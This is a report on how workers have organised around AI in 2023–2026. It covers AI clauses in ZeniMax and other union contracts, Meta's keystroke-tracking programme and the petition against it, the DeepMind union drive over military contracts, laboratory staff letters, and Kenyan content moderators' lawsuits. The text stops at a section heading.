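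Workers at ZeniMax, a game company that Microsoft owns, formed a union in January 2023. About 600 testers at Activision followed in March 2024, and developers at Bethesda Game Studios and over 500 people who make World of Warcraft unionized that July. About 450 developers of the Diablo games joined in 2025. Many of the later unions are "wall-to-wall", meaning that a studio's artists, programmers, designers and testers all belong to the same union. Artists tend to be more hostile to generative AI than programmers, and a shared union makes it harder for a company to settle with its programmers and leave its artists unprotected.

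It is hard to say how many of these workers would have organised without the agreement. Layoffs also gave them a strong motive. Developers at id Software, which makes the Doom games, formed their union in 2025 in response to mass cuts at Microsoft's Xbox division. But neutrality removes one of the main risks of a union drive, that managers will try to talk people out of it or punish its leaders.

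### The ZeniMax clause

Game testers at ZeniMax reached an agreement on AI with Microsoft in December 2023, winning the first AI protections that a union had bargained for in the US technology industry. The two sides did not reach a tentative deal on the full contract until May 2025. It later became the first ratified union contract at Microsoft in North America.

Under the contract, AI must support workers and not replace them, and management must notify the union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Negotiating first gives the testers a say while the company can still change its plans. The Skagit newspapers' contract, by contrast, requires negotiation only over the tools' effects.

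The promise that AI will support workers is harder to assess. Microsoft advertises its own AI products as assistants, so it could accept the principle without changing much. If a tool found half the faults in a game, the company could say it supported testers even if it later needed fewer of them. The union would have a good argument that Microsoft had broken the promise if testers lost their jobs straight after the tool arrived, but a much weaker one if the company did not replace testers who left.

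The clause also does not address layoffs with other causes, which have been common in the games industry. In July 2026, workers at Bethesda, which ZeniMax owns, rallied over layoffs.

Voice and movement performers, who work under a separate contract, held the long strike over AI in games. Developers have no such industry-wide agreement. In March 2025 CWA launched United Videogame Workers, which individual workers can join directly wherever they work, and it soon had over 550 members. As a minority union it has no AI clause to enforce, but it can support people who want union recognition at their own studio. CWA members have also protested at the Game Awards, an annual ceremony that many studio executives attend.

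### Which clauses restrict replacement?

Of the three main contracts, only ZeniMax's addresses replacement by AI directly:

| Contract | Notice of AI tools | Bargaining | Limits on replacing people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZeniMax | Before deployment | Before deployment | AI must support workers, not replace them |
| University of California | No specific AI clause in the union's summary | General duty to bargain over working conditions | Vacancies, seniority and rehire rights, whatever the cause of a layoff |
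| New York Times Tech Guild | Required, the union says; in dispute | Required, the union says; in dispute. A committee also discusses AI | Just cause for discipline, but no AI-specific limit that the union has publicised |

MissionWired's three-year contract is roughly comparable to ZeniMax's. It has protections against the "misuse" of AI, and Kelsey Evans, a data engineer there, said it would make sure that tools "enhance our jobs, rather than replace them". The strength of those protections depends largely on how the contract defines "misuse".

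If ZeniMax introduced a tool that did most of a software tester's work, the union would hear about it beforehand and could bargain over what she does next. If the company dismissed her anyway, the union could argue that AI had replaced her. A tester at the university facing the same tool might get less warning, but she would have a claim to the next suitable vacancy without having to show why she had lost her job. At the Times, the contract would help a tester most if managers used the tool's figures to discipline her for being slow. It might do much less for her if they decided they no longer needed a tester.

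## What have employees of large technology companies done about AI in their own jobs?

Most employees of Meta, Google, Amazon and Oracle have no collective agreement. When managers there install a tracking tool or move engineers to different work, no contract requires them to give notice, and no arbitrator can make them reverse the decision. Staff who object have mostly used petitions and open letters, and a few have started union drives. The most eventful of these disputes took place at Meta in 2026, after the company began collecting data from employees' computers to train AI.

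### What Meta recorded

Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) to staff in April. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) describes software on US employees' work computers that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. The software covered hundreds of websites, including LinkedIn, GitHub and Slack, and US staff could not opt out, according to RTÉ.

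Meta wanted to train agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta said in its announcement that AI models were good at coding but still struggled with simple things like "choosing from dropdowns and keyboard shortcuts". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told an internal meeting that "AI models learn by watching really smart people do things", according to eNCA's *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy*.

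The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* makes one demand, that Meta not collect computer-use data from employees, contract workers or interns to train AI models. The signatories objected to the lack of consent and thought the data would be unsafe, but they did not ask Meta to stop building agents. They wrote that it was "inevitable" that the software would pick up Social Security numbers and health information, and pointed out that Irish regulators had fined Meta €91 million in 2024 for storing user passwords in plain text. They also complained that nobody had shown them a completed privacy review and that executives could opt out.

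On 12 May, employees put up flyers for the petition in at least five US offices. According to The Free Press Journal, some went up in cafeterias and bathrooms, and Meta reportedly took some down. Other employees refused to install MCI and tolerated a persistent notification on their screens. The flyers and the petition both cited the National Labor Relations Act, The Jerusalem Post reports. The Act protects such petitions.

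By September the petition had over 1,800 signatures. Meta had roughly 80,000 employees before it cut a tenth of them in May, so only a little over 2 per cent of the workforce signed. The share among US staff, whose computers Meta was tracking, must have been higher. Many signed with their names and job titles just as the company was deciding whom to lay off, which may have discouraged others who agreed with them.

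### The "draft" and the layoffs

Within days of the flyers, Meta gave its employees two more reasons to be angry. On 18 May it told 7,000 of them they were moving to new groups working on AI products, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). Two days later it laid off about 8,000 people.

Meta employees called the transfers "the draft". Most of those affected went to a unit called Applied AI, where experienced engineers labelled data for the company's models. One employee asked on an internal chat, which Bansal saw, whether they could swap places with someone being laid off. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that even the chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". Some of the engineers found the work mind-numbing, while others thought they were helping to automate their own jobs. Better-designed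 tasks would address the first complaint but could worsen the second.

Mark Zuckerberg admitted in a June memo that Meta had made mistakes in reshaping its workforce around AI, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift* (2026). He also promised no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, according to Small's *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta ‘Made Mistakes’* (2026). Later that month, Meta told the engineers transferred to AI training work that it would "defer to each individual's choice" about whether to stay, according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026).

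The petition probably had little to do with that reversal, because it did not mention transfers. Resignations look like a better explanation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that many of Meta's software engineers, including some the company had not reassigned, began interviewing elsewhere, and that Meta was losing some of its best engineers and product managers. Tech workers have less bargaining power than in 2018, but losing its most sought-after engineers can still hurt a company that is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

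It is less clear why Meta dropped a second round of layoffs planned for November. Executives had considered shrinking some teams by up to 60 per cent. Zuckerberg called off the planning just before the May layoffs took effect, when employees were already in "open revolt", according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. The timing suggests that the protests may have influenced him. Reuters, whose investigation uncovered the plan, could not establish what changed his mind, and Meta described the larger cuts as scenarios it had never assumed it would carry out in full, Arise News reports.

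In July, 26 employees sued Meta over the May layoffs, alleging that it had used AI systems that disproportionately selected people on medical or family leave, according to ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue, alleging layoff picks hit workers* (2026). Tilo (2026) reports in *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* that Meta maintains such decisions are "made by people". If the employees win, a court can order Meta to compensate them, which a petition cannot do. But they have to show unlawful discrimination, so an employee whom software picked for a lawful reason would have no such claim.

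### Why the tracking stopped

Meta made its first concession on MCI at the start of June. It strengthened the privacy protections, let some staff request exemptions and allowed employees to pause the tracker for 30 minutes, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). The pause would help an employee check a bank account or fill in a visa form, but keeping the tracker off for an eight-hour day would have taken 16 pauses, assuming Meta allowed that. The concession also addressed some practical complaints better than the question of consent. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* mentions laptop batteries running down and home internet use surging because the tracker sent so much data.

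The petition's supporters replied that they wanted Meta to scrap MCI "entirely, immediately, forever". Meta suspended the tracker on 22 June, but in response to a security complaint rather than the petition. Quartz (2026) reports that an employee had filed the formal complaint after finding that people across Meta could access sensitive data the tracker had collected, including private conversations.

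In mid-September the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and Meta said participation would be optional if it resumed. The petition had asked Meta not to collect any data, but Meta collected it for about two months. Business Standard reports that the company has not explained how it used that data or whether it trained any models on it.

The security complaint was clearly the immediate cause of the suspension, and Meta might have suspended the tracker even if nobody had signed the petition. The petition probably had more influence on what happened afterwards, because a company facing no organised opposition could have fixed the access controls and switched the tracker back on within weeks.

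The petition had also warned of this kind of exposure, which made it harder for Meta to treat the leak as bad luck. By promising to make participation optional, Meta conceded much of the signatories' argument about consent, though it could still break that promise.

### The union drive in Britain

In May, a group of Meta's British employees began organising with United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), a branch of the Communication Workers Union. Paul (2026) reports that they recruited through a website called Leanin.uk. Eleanor Payne, a UTAW organiser, said the workers' complaints included job cuts, "draconian surveillance" and having to train the systems "being positioned to replace them". News reports described MCI as a programme for US staff, so the British employees may have been organising partly because they expected it to be extended to them later.

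One of the organisers, who works in London, changed their name on internal platforms to "Union Rep" and began asking colleagues what they wanted to do. Meta has about 5,000 staff in Britain. For an application covering all of them, the union needs 10 per cent, or 500, as members before the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that handles recognition disputes, will consider it. The union then has to show majority support, so the organiser was too optimistic in telling Bansal that it needed only 500 sign-ups to win recognition. By June the drive had a "good number" of sign-ups, and the organiser hoped to go "from hundreds to thousands". No application for recognition appears to have become public by early December 2026.

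In September, Meta agreed to let Prospect, a different union with over 160,000 members across Britain, talk to its 5,000 UK staff and recruit among them, according to *Prospect union strikes deal with Meta to open up access* (Kelly, 2026). The deal gives Prospect access but not recognition, so Meta does not have to bargain with it about AI or anything else. A new legal right of access for unions took effect in October, and Meta may have wanted to settle terms before the law required it to.

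The agreement could still cause problems for UTAW. Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that, under the new rules, the CAC may reasonably refuse a union access to workers if their employer already recognises another independent union or has a statutory access agreement with one. Meta's deal predates the statutory right, so it is presumably voluntary and would not count. But if Meta later recognised Prospect for the same staff, that could block a UTAW application altogether. Employees who joined UTAW to fight surveillance would then depend on how much priority Prospect gave the issue.

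### Letters at Oracle and Amazon

The laid-off Oracle employees who asked for better severance in April had a much harder time than Meta's staff. They lived in several countries and no longer shared a workplace, so they organised through a Slack channel that grew to hundreds of members. They said Oracle's severance was below the industry standard and that the company had used them to train AI systems before dismissing them. None of their demands would have restricted Oracle's use of AI.

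Oracle's insistence on individual letters removed most of the advantage of writing together. A company that receives one letter with 600 signatures has to consider what it would cost to agree to everyone's request and how a refusal would look. It can answer 600 separate letters one at a time, and nobody outside the company can compare the replies. One organiser told Bansal that requests went through a ticketing portal and that an anonymous personnel representative answered them without explanation. "You don't know who you're talking to that can actually make a decision," the organiser said.

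In November 2025, over 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter criticising how fast the company was building and adopting AI. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff group that had previously campaigned on the company's emissions, organised the letter. The signatories wanted Amazon to power its AI with clean energy and prevent its use for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. They also wanted working groups that included non-managers to have a say in how teams used AI and in any AI-related layoffs. Amazon defended its climate record in response, and does not appear to have set up the working groups.

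The three campaigns had very different results:

| Campaign | What workers asked for | What the company did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta petition, 2026 | No collection of computer-use data to train AI | Allowed short pauses; suspended the programme after a data exposure; said any return would be optional |
| Oracle letter, 2026 | Higher severance and longer healthcare | Accepted only individual letters; no improvement reported |
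| Amazon letter, 2025 | Clean energy, limits on harmful uses, and a say for non-managers | Defended its climate record; no working groups reported |

Meta's staff came closest to getting what they wanted. They had the advantage of still working for the company, and MCI needed their cooperation because it learned from what they did at their desks. Their demand was also narrow enough for Meta to meet by switching something off. Amazon's employees asked for a share in decisions that managers normally keep for themselves, which is a large concession to make in response to a letter. Oracle's former employees could no longer withhold their work. Even at Meta, the petition on its own produced only the pauses and exemptions.

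### What the Alphabet Workers Union can get from Google

The Alphabet Workers Union has tried to organize a more lasting effort than a petition. Its current campaign, Googlers for Job Security, asks for voluntary exit packages, an end to rating quotas, and protections for workers on visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. None of these demands concerns AI directly, but they would help an engineer whose job was at risk for any reason, much as the University of California's contract does.

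In May 2026, members of the Alphabet Workers Union-CWA collected signatures from colleagues waiting in line at an employee day at Google I/O, Google's annual product event, according to Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *In Wake of Meta Layoffs, Alphabet Workers Union-CWA Calls on Tech Workers* (2026). Meta laid off workers during the event, and the union's executive board used the layoffs to argue that products at companies like Meta and Google "don't exist without our labor". It urged tech workers to organize rather than mourn.

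The Alphabet Workers Union is a minority union and cannot make Google bargain, so it depends on persuasion. Google could choose to offer exit packages to avoid the resentment that forced layoffs cause. But if the company offered packages one year and dropped them the next, the union could not take it to arbitration. Quotas for performance ratings are even harder to monitor, because managers could keep an informal target after Google dropped the official one.

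Dan Freedman, the Google engineer who complained about having to use AI that "doesn't work", says conversations about organising have doubled in the past year. He sees job security as a first step, after which the union "can start making more powerful demands". That order makes some sense, because people who fear for their jobs are less likely to challenge how their managers use AI. But the union may wait a long time for job security if it has no contract.

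### Help for people starting from nothing

Kaitlin Cort, who helped the Oracle workers set up their Slack channel, founded What We Will, a new group for tech workers affected by AI. She talks to several workers a day. Some have not yet convinced a single colleague of their idea, while others have quietly spoken to ten or more and are ready to act. Cort told Bansal that most of those who come to her now want to form a union, which "was not the case before". She says existing organising materials often don't suit tech workers, so her group is writing its own.

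Tech Workers Coalition's website *workersdecide.tech* offers similar resources for people who object to an AI rollout. A group calling itself the AI Chaos Prevention Committee built the site after surveying other workers. Its members come from groups including Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the Times Tech Guild and Turkopticon, an organisation of workers on Amazon's platform for small online tasks.

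The site has material on starting conversations with colleagues, choosing demands and tactics, and finding messages that appeal to people with different views of AI. The coalition asks workers who dislike a rollout to use these resources to begin making it an issue that colleagues can organise around, to share the site with friends who have similar problems, and to write in about what their managers did and how staff responded. It wants people to act early, while each company is still a test case and its rules on AI are not yet settled.

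If a manager tells a team of programmers to use a coding agent for every task, one of them might first ask the others, one at a time, what bothers them about the order. If most of them like the agent but hate having their usage counted, a demand to end the counting will win more support than a demand to remove the agent. They could then take that demand to the manager together, which makes it harder to single anyone out.

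The coalition makes this kind of conversation harder by claiming that AI has a "general lack of economic utility" and that, in its experience, AI cannot replace workers' labour. Programmers who now hand whole tasks to an agent are unlikely to believe that, and some of them are organising because they think AI can replace them. The site's main demand, that workers rather than managers should choose their tools, does not depend on the tools being bad.

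## What have the people who build AI models tried to stop?

Some employees of AI developers worry less about their own working conditions than about how customers use their employers' models, or what future models might do. Most of them want to rule out particular uses, especially autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have come closest to forming a union for this purpose. At the start of December 2026, roughly 1,200 people in its London office were about to vote on unionizing.

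### The contracts behind the DeepMind union

After the protests over Project Maven in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google quietly removed that promise from its website in February 2025. That year about 300 DeepMind employees in London organised with the Communication Workers Union (CWU), a British union that also has members at Meta.

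They mainly tried to stop their companies from supplying two customers, the first of which was Israel. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021, Google and Amazon build data centres in Israel and supply cloud storage to its public bodies. The contract forbids the companies to shut down the service or deny it to particular government entities (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). Google would therefore risk breaching the contract if it cut off the Israeli military, even if its managers agreed with the staff. Google has said the work is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads".

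The second customer was the US Defense Department. In late April 2026 Google agreed to let it use the Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Critics said this left few enforceable limits on autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans. Over 600 Google employees had urged the company not to sign, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). About 20 directors and vice presidents were among them. More than 100 DeepMind employees had also signed an internal letter demanding that nobody use the laboratory's research or models for weapons development or autonomous targeting.

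### What the 98 per cent vote measured

A week later, on 5 May, the CWU announced that 98 per cent had voted to seek recognition. Only CWU members at DeepMind voted. The union's statement, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), gives the same percentage but not the number of votes. Middle East Eye's *Google DeepMind staff unionise over Israel and US military ties* reports that "hundreds" voted to unionise.

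If 300 members had voted, 98 per cent would be 294 people, about a quarter of the London office. The real number may be higher, since the CWU says unprecedented numbers had joined in the preceding months. But people who have already joined a union are very likely to want their employer to recognise it, so the result is little evidence of what their colleagues want. Google's spokesperson told Nolan there had been "no vote to unionize", which was correct if that means a vote of everyone the union would represent.

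The members wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the promise it had dropped. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects for moral reasons.

The right to refuse is probably the easiest of these for Google to grant, because a manager can give the work to somebody else. But it would do little for many of the people who are unhappy. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently through the national grid. Liguori told Breese that this civilian work amounted to "building the nice face of the devil", because the company talked about such work and kept quiet about Nimbus. An engineer who improves Gemini's reasoning may have no separate military project to refuse, because the improvement reaches every customer, including the Pentagon.

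An ethics body could deal with that problem if it could block contracts, but managers could overrule a purely advisory one as easily as they ignored the letters. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might regain influence through a seat on the company's ethics or deployment reviews, or even on Alphabet's board.

### Would recognition let staff bargain over weapons?

The CWU was seeking recognition at DeepMind jointly with Unite, another large British union. DeepMind's managers refused voluntary recognition in a letter of 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that this opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) to order recognition.

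Six months later Google had still not recognised either of them. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that a ballot of the London staff was coming soon. The union will win if more people vote yes than no. Its organisers hope that over half of the 1,200 will vote, so as few as 301 yes votes could be enough. The members who joined in 2025 could almost supply that number, if they have all stayed.

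Winning recognition would not oblige Google to discuss its defence contracts. Google said in May that it had declined to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). It now argues that staff could negotiate only over those subjects, Steinhorn reports. The law mostly favours Google on this point, because when the CAC orders recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add other subjects.

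The unions' own paperwork reflects this. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks employees to support bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays". The petition is part of a wider campaign at Google's British offices, which began after the 2023 layoffs and concerned reorganisations, pay and performance reviews. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an application by the two unions over Google UK, but the company still had no recognised union in May 2026.

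A recognised union could still bargain over ethics indirectly, for example by accepting a smaller pay rise in return for a right to refuse military work. Well-paid researchers may be more willing than most employees to make that trade, but Google would be free to reject it. The comparison with Hollywood is discouraging, because the writers and actors won their AI clauses in negotiations that employers had to hold anyway, over matters that plainly affected members' jobs.

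In November Google agreed to let a rival union, Prospect, which had gained access to Meta's staff, recruit at its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Google has not recognised Prospect either, but employees who mainly want help with pay or redundancy now have another union to join, one that did not grow out of a campaign against military contracts.

### The research strike

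The CWU says its campaign includes "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini. No such strike appears to have taken place by early December 2026. Liguori, who supports the idea, told Steinhorn, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

It is hard to predict how much damage a strike would do. An actors' strike stops filming the same day, but Gemini would keep answering questions if researchers stopped improving it, so Google might not be hurt until its next model came out late or worse than a competitor's. Liguori argues that these systems need continuous maintenance and that the companies "cannot afford strikes". That could be true of the engineers who keep the service running, but they are not necessarily the people who object to the Pentagon deal.

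A research strike is also legally risky. British law protects strikers from dismissal only if their union has held a formal ballot and the dispute is mainly about matters such as employment terms or the allocation of work. A strike for the right to refuse military projects might qualify, but a strike to make Google cancel Nimbus probably would not, so British researchers are in much the same position as American engineers who want their employer to drop a customer.

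### What laboratory staff have asked for in open letters

Letters need no ballot and no recognition, and staff at several laboratories have tried them:

| Letter | Who signed | What they wanted | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | 738 of 770 employees | Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive, and the board's resignation | Altman returned within days and most of the board left |
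| "Right to warn", June 2024 | 13 current and former laboratory staff | Freedom to report and discuss risks | DeepMind still had a lifetime ban on criticism in 2026 |
| Support for Anthropic, February 2026 | Over 300 employees of Google and OpenAI | The same limits on military use that Anthropic was defending | Both companies signed Pentagon agreements |
| Google, April 2026 | Over 600 employees | No classified deal with the Pentagon | Google signed |

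In 2024, 13 people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter asking AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two had links to DeepMind. Six withheld their names. The signers believed that AI could cause serious harm, including human extinction, but they did not ask anyone to stop developing it. They wanted companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to protect people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and that much of what worried them was not illegal.

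OpenAI had been making departing employees choose between a promise not to criticise the company and the shares they had already earned. It ended this practice in May 2024, after press reports but before the letter came out, so the letter cannot have caused the change.

DeepMind's terms lasted longer. When Liguori resigned in October 2026, she published an employment agreement that barred researchers for life from disparaging the company. She told Steinhorn that no other leading laboratory had such a restrictive clause. By 5 November staff were challenging it, arguing that it could silence warnings about AI risks, and Google said it would ease the terms for new employees, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Breese reported a day later that Google had also reversed its position on gagging former staff,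 and by December the company was looking at how to amend existing contracts. This was close to the 2024 signatories' first request, and Liguori's resignation and the agreement she published seem to have done more to bring it about than their letter.

The February 2026 letter was unusual because its signatories were defending a competitor. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". In May, Anthropic was challenging that label in court.

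The employees had a sound reason to write across company lines. If one developer refuses a use and another permits it, the military still gets what it wants and the first developer loses the business, so a refusal is much more effective if competitors join it. Instead, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all made agreements similar to Google's by early May. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's announcement included eight companies.

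### Do scarce researchers have more power than other workers?

Steinhorn, who sympathises with the union, argues that DeepMind's researchers are unusually hard to replace. The laboratory has had no layoffs in years, and its HR staff worry a lot about people leaving. Employees told her that managers had been "timid" in opposing the union. She also argues that AI changes too quickly for newcomers to catch up, but this is less convincing, since a laboratory can hire people who do the same work for a competitor.

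The best evidence for her view comes from OpenAI in November 2023, when about 96 per cent of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft and the board gave way within days. But the staff risked very little, because Microsoft was ready to employ them. Investors were also pressing for the return of Altman, the popular chief executive the staff wanted back, and meeting that demand cost the company no revenue. None of this was true of the campaign against the Pentagon deal, and the 600 people who signed the Google letter were well under 1 per cent of the company's workforce.

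Current and former Google employees told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their influence since 2018. The researcher who hoped for a seat on the ethics review thought this influence had never been very direct, and that staff succeed by making the cost of controversial projects "high enough that they are not worth it".

Some objectors quit before they can exert that pressure. Alex Turner, who researched AI safety at DeepMind, spent months urging the company to put stronger restrictions in its Pentagon deal, then resigned because, he said, the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives his account. Liguori had helped with the union drive before she quit, and told Steinhorn that she could no longer find the motivation to work there. The BBC spoke to several other people who had left DeepMind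 over military work or were preparing to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

Resignation puts the most pressure on a company when the person is hard to replace and many others might follow, as with Meta's engineers in the summer of 2026. At DeepMind, the departures have been few enough for Google to absorb. They also remove committed supporters from an office where a few hundred votes could decide the ballot. But Liguori could speak much more freely after leaving, and the publicity may be partly why managers have become more cautious.

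So far researchers have won a concession on what they may say about Google, but none on whom it sells to. The concession they won requires the company to give up almost nothing. To influence sales, they would probably need something closer to OpenAI's 96 per cent than to DeepMind's 98 per cent, and they may not have long. Some DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

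### Protests to halt AI development

Groups outside the laboratories have gone further and called for development to stop. Stop AI, which activists founded in Oakland, California, in 2024, wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual work. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In late 2025 the group expelled a co-founder after a violent dispute, then warned OpenAI and the police that he might attack the company. He disappeared and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack followed. The episode probably did not make it easier for OpenAI's staff to be seen with the protesters.

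Other protests have been peaceful, and some have been very small. About two dozen people attended a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco on 17 September 2026, outside the software company Salesforce's annual conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). In October, protesters nationwide called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for Congress to regulate it. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) describes the people who rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters that day as activists, not as employees of the company.

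Some reports have called the marches of 14 November 2026 a tech workers' march. There seems to be no public count of how many marchers worked in technology, let alone at an AI developer, so the name is poor evidence that AI lab staff now support a halt. People can also join such a march without the risk that an OpenAI engineer would take.

These protesters and the DeepMind organisers disagree partly about which danger matters most. Liguori left over existing military contracts, which Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts with "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse". The two concerns can go together, as they did for Turner, who worked on AI safety and resigned over weapons and surveillance. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people at American laboratories worry more about AI's threat to humanity than about defence contracts,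 and that this might be enough to start a union there. The same employee had heard that some people at Anthropic were interested in organising, partly because they feared that the company's governance would concentrate power. This account is second-hand, and no union drive at Anthropic appears to have become public.

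## How do the workers who label data and moderate content organise?

AI companies also depend on people who work far from their laboratories and have much less bargaining power than a DeepMind researcher. Some rate a chatbot's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the answers that raters prefer. Others label data, for example by tagging passages as violent or sexual so that a developer can train a filter to catch similar material before it reaches users. Content moderators remove such material from social networks, and their decisions can become training data too. The Journal reports that annotators in Ireland moderate posts and teach AI tools how to respond to disturbing or criminal prompts.

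Many data labellers and content moderators work for contractors. The client often decides which tools they use and how fast they must work, while the contractor pays them and handles any dismissals. A union can win recognition from the contractor and still struggle to raise pay, because the money comes from the client. The client can also end the contract, eliminating the jobs of the workers the union represents. Christy Hoffman, head of the international union federation UNI Global, said this model pushes responsibility "down the supply chain", according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026).

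### What Kenyan moderators have won in court

Fifty-one workers in Nairobi labelled material for OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2021 and 2022, including graphic and violent text and images, for less than two dollars an hour. They later alleged lasting psychological harm and said nobody had told them clearly what the job involved. Their employer was Sama, a San Francisco company that also did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to Hellerstein's *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023).

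The Facebook moderators' sworn statements give the most detailed account of how Sama and its client divided control. The Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023) summarises the evidence of Mahlet Yilma Lemma, who applied in Ethiopia for a call centre job and learned during training in Nairobi what the work was. She said Meta controlled the training materials, the software, the standards, the number of moderators and their pay. She had to judge each video from its first and last 15 seconds and average no more than a minute per item. She had to get through 500 to 1,000 items a day, and even 500 would take more than eight hours at a minute each.

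On 1 May 2023, over 150 people who had worked on ChatGPT, TikTok and Facebook through contractors formed the African Content Moderators Union, with support from the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya. Joining was riskier for them than for most new union members, because many of the Facebook moderators were foreigners whose work permits depended on their jobs. Non-disclosure agreements also barred them from discussing the work, even with their families. In January 2025, the Data Labelers Association began separately organising Kenyans who label data.

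Secrecy also makes it hard for workers to know whom to confront. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the union and Personaldata.io, a Swiss non-profit, mapped the flow of data from 39 African countries through subcontractors to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. A labeller who knows only an outsourcing firm's name could use such a map to find which company might be able to raise her pay.

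The moderators have put much of their effort into lawsuits. Toussaint Nothias of New York University traces the first to May 2022, when Daniel Motaung, a former Sama moderator from South Africa, accused Sama and Meta of human trafficking, poor mental health support and union busting. In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop moderating for Meta, which the moderators said put 260 jobs at risk. Forty-three moderators sued that March, and the number of plaintiffs later grew to about 185. They called the redundancies retaliation for Motaung's case and alleged that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama.

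In June 2023 a judge found that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. The judge also stopped the redundancies and ordered psychiatric care. The ruling was remarkable because the moderators' contracts did not name Meta, but it was interim and brought them little. Mediation failed later that year, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of "buying time". In December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

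In September 2024, the Court of Appeal confirmed that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, although the company had argued that it did not operate there. But the court lifted the orders protecting their jobs, because these had no end date and the lower court had not heard the companies first, according to Muthoni (2024), in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*.

Neither case appears to have reached a full hearing by early December 2026. In April the labour court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to face cross-examination on her statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The court also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended petition. In November the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was still calling for compensation and tighter rules for outsourcing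 (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026).

A newer lawsuit concerns AI training directly. Thirty former Sama workers say they labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses, much of it sexual or violent, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement when they complained. One says details of the project leaked and Sama then made him redundant on 30 April 2026. The workers want the court to cancel the agreement and award them 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Cancelling the agreement could also help people outside the case, because it is hard for workers to campaign for better conditions if they aren't allowed to describe their current ones.

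### Who employs the people who rate Google's answers?

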